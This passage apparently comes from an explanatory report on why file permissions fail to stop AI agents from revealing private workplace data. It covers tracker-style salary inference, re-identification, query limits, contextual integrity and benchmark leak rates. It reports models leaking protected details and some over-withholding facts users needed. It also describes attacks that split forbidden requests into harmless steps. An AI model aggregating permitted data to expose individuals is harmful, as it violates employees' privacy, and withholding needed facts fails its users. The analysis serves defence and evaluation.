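5 × £54,000 − 4 × £52,000 = £270,000 − £208,000 = £62,000.

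If a team of n people has an average salary of A₁ before someone joins and A₂ afterwards, the newcomer earns (n + 1)A₂ − nA₁. The analyst was allowed to see both averages, so every permission check passes, and neither answer contains anyone's salary. An assistant that can read both budget reports could quickly do this calculation, perhaps while explaining why the engineering budget went up.

Database researchers have known for decades that statistics about groups can reveal information about individuals. A natural defence is to refuse statistics about fewer than four people, but that would still allow the average salary of a team of four before and after someone joins, from which an analyst could work out the newcomer's salary. The analyst wouldn't have to wait for someone to join, either. If only one engineer has been hired since the start of June, subtracting the total pay of engineers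 hired before June from the total pay of all engineers gives that person's salary. This is a simple tracker attack, which uses permitted queries about larger groups to work out a figure that the database would refuse to give directly.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares tracker attacks with what an AI agent can do when it combines records, support tickets, messages and code changes. The comparison is inexact because the research on tracker attacks assumed a fixed set of data and statistical queries, whereas an agent draws on many changing sources and reasons about them in ordinary language. That makes the agent's conclusions much harder to predict, and a more capable agent will draw more of them.

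In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) calls this aggregation inference and argues that it would remain a problem even if nobody could hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Tallam, who works for an AI company, cites an attack that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. That figure includes some attacks that used methods other than combining facts.

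The same thing can happen to data that the firm believes is anonymous. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents can identify people by combining clues that don't identify anyone on their own. If the firm publishes staff survey comments with each person's department and starting year but no name, the assistant could match them against the staff directory. In a firm of 50, many combinations of department and year will fit only one person.

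Some similar-looking questions are much easier to block. *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes a user who may see Alice's salary but not Charlie's, and who asks for Alice's only if Charlie's meets some condition. Getting an answer reveals something about Charlie's pay. But an ordinary permission check will block the request, because the assistant has to fetch Charlie's salary to test the condition. The same check doesn't block the two averages, because the software never fetches a forbidden record.

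Tests of complete assistants also suggest that combining steps is a weak point. CoSec, by Chen and colleagues, included tasks in which plausible operations on files and tools together moved protected data to the wrong people. Agents disclosed protected information in 70% of these scenarios on average, compared with 60% when another participant pressured them directly. With the Hermes program, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked in only 10% of the scenarios with hidden instructions but in 85% of those with combined steps, so a firm that tested it only for prompt injection would have seriously underestimated how often it leaks.

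### Query limits and vaguer answers

A query budget limits how many questions a person may ask about the same data. It would slow someone who needs dozens of questions to narrow down a salary, but an analyst can get the two averages with only two questions, which can be a month apart. The software could instead check the averages it has already given the analyst and refuse a new one if its group differs by one person from an earlier group. This check would miss an average that the analyst saw in a slide deck or heard from a colleague.

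*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) suggests also refusing to share any fact that would reveal the forbidden one. Protecting the new engineer's pay would then mean withholding the June average too. This works if someone can list the revealing facts in advance, but the list may be long, and each addition denies people something they had a legitimate reason to know.

Less precise answers are often a better solution. If the firm rounds a team's average salary to the nearest £1,000 both before and after a fifth person joins, each average can be off by £500, so the salary calculated from them can be off by up to 5 × £500 + 4 × £500 = £4,500 in either direction. The analyst learns only that the new engineer earns between £57,500 and £66,500. If a department grows from 50 people to 51, the error can reach £50,500, which makes the calculation useless. The firm could also publish averages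 once a year, when several people will usually have joined or left. Neither measure requires the assistant to recognise an attack, but both work only for numbers, not for something like a set of emails that together reveal a planned merger.

### The recipient and the purpose

An access control list also doesn't record why someone needs a fact. Suppose an engineer applies for a mortgage and asks HR to confirm their salary to the lender. The HR manager should send the figure, even though the lender can't open the salary file. If a recruiter from a rival firm asks for the same figure, the manager should refuse, although the file and its access control list are the same in both cases.

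Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) judges a disclosure by whether it follows the norms of the setting in which people originally shared the information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the theory's five parameters for describing a disclosure: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the terms on which the data passes from sender to recipient. In the mortgage case, the engineer's request supplies the terms. An ACL specifies who may open the file but not on what terms, and it treats everything in the file as one type of data. European data protection law also limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires, as Srivastav and colleagues note in arguing for graduated disclosure.

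The theory also takes into account how people came to share something. If the firm buys a competitor and merges the two HR groups, the ACLs may immediately give each team access to the other's old files. Chen and colleagues assume that old material keeps its original audience after a merger unless someone decides otherwise. By that standard, agents disclosed protected information in 72% of the scenarios that followed a merger, the highest rate among the eight kinds of change the researchers tested. An administrator can avoid the problem by giving the merged group a new folder and leaving access to the old ones unchanged.

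### Tests of models on contextual integrity

If permissions can't express purpose, a model might be able to judge it. The most encouraging results come from tests with written rules. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a document, a task and a privacy policy, then had another model try to extract the protected details. Some policies named the forbidden fields. Others set conditions, such as sharing a patient's medication only with a clinician, or allowed partial answers, such as the country but not the city.

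Leading models withheld more than 99% of the protected details, while the weakest small models leaked over half. Yes-or-no questions and gradual questioning extracted the most. The scoring matches text and can miss a paraphrase, so the true leakage is probably higher. Some models also protected data partly by saying too little. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% of the protected details but shared only 75% of the details the task required.

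Models do much worse when they have to work out the norms themselves. In CI-Work, an agent reads files and messages that its user is allowed to see, then writes to someone who should receive only some of the contents. Each of the 125 workplace tasks normally includes four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't get, such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation. The models revealed at least one forbidden fact in 16% to 51% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed.

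Fu and colleagues found that users can unintentionally increase privacy violations by listing sources for the agent to consult. Doing so nearly doubled GPT-5's violation rate, and the agent also left out more of the necessary facts. Telling GPT-5 to consider privacy first reduced violations from 28% to 21–22%, but the share of necessary facts that reached the recipient fell from 93% to 81–85%.

Group chats are harder still, because every fact the assistant shares has to be suitable for everyone who will read it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) placed an assistant in 562 workplace group chats, where it spoke for one employee and remembered private details about that person, such as an illness. If colleagues ask who can work late on Thursday and the employee has a hospital appointment then, the assistant should say only that the employee isn't available.

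| What the assistant was told, and who would read the reply | GPT-5.5: replies with a leak | GPT-5.5: useful replies | Gemini 2.5 Pro: replies with a leak | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to tell this person; one reader | 14% | – | 10% | – |
| Which people not to tell; whole group | 27% | – | 23% | – |
| No privacy instructions; whole group | 49% | 82% | 39% | 75% |
| Strict general privacy instructions; whole group | 9% | 66% | 9% | 66% |
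| To check each detail step by step; whole group | 13% | 72% | 18% | 74% |

The first two rows appear to cover a smaller set of chats, so comparisons with the others are approximate. The test is also strict, because it counts any disclosure of a private detail as a leak, though some employees wouldn't mind their team knowing. Even so, GPT-5.5 leaked in more than a quarter of its replies to a group when the people to exclude were named.

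To find out why, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked the models separately who was in the chat, who already knew the private detail and who should hear it. Small models often lost track of the people. The strongest models leaked mostly because they misjudged what suited the whole group, or leaked even when they had answered all the separate questions correctly. A model's correct explanation of a privacy rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule.

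The models tested in CI-Work and MuPPET are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better. But people also don't always agree on what the assistant should share. Human reviewers agreed with CI-Work's division of facts into necessary and forbidden 82.5% to 95% of the time. If two managers at the firm would disagree about whether to mention something, the assistant can't satisfy both.

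File permissions have a practical advantage over a model's sense of what is appropriate, because the firm can correct them more precisely. When it finds a wrong entry in an ACL, someone can fix that entry, and every program that checks the list will follow the correction.

For routine tasks, the firm can limit permissions to what each task needs. When the engineer asks HR to confirm a salary to a lender, ordinary software could give the assistant only that salary and the lender's address. But someone has to define each task in advance, and the necessary facts have to be stored separately from the sensitive ones. CI-Work's meeting transcripts mix the two, as do many real ones, so the HR manager would still have to read the assistant's summary of a meeting before sending it to anyone who wasn't there.
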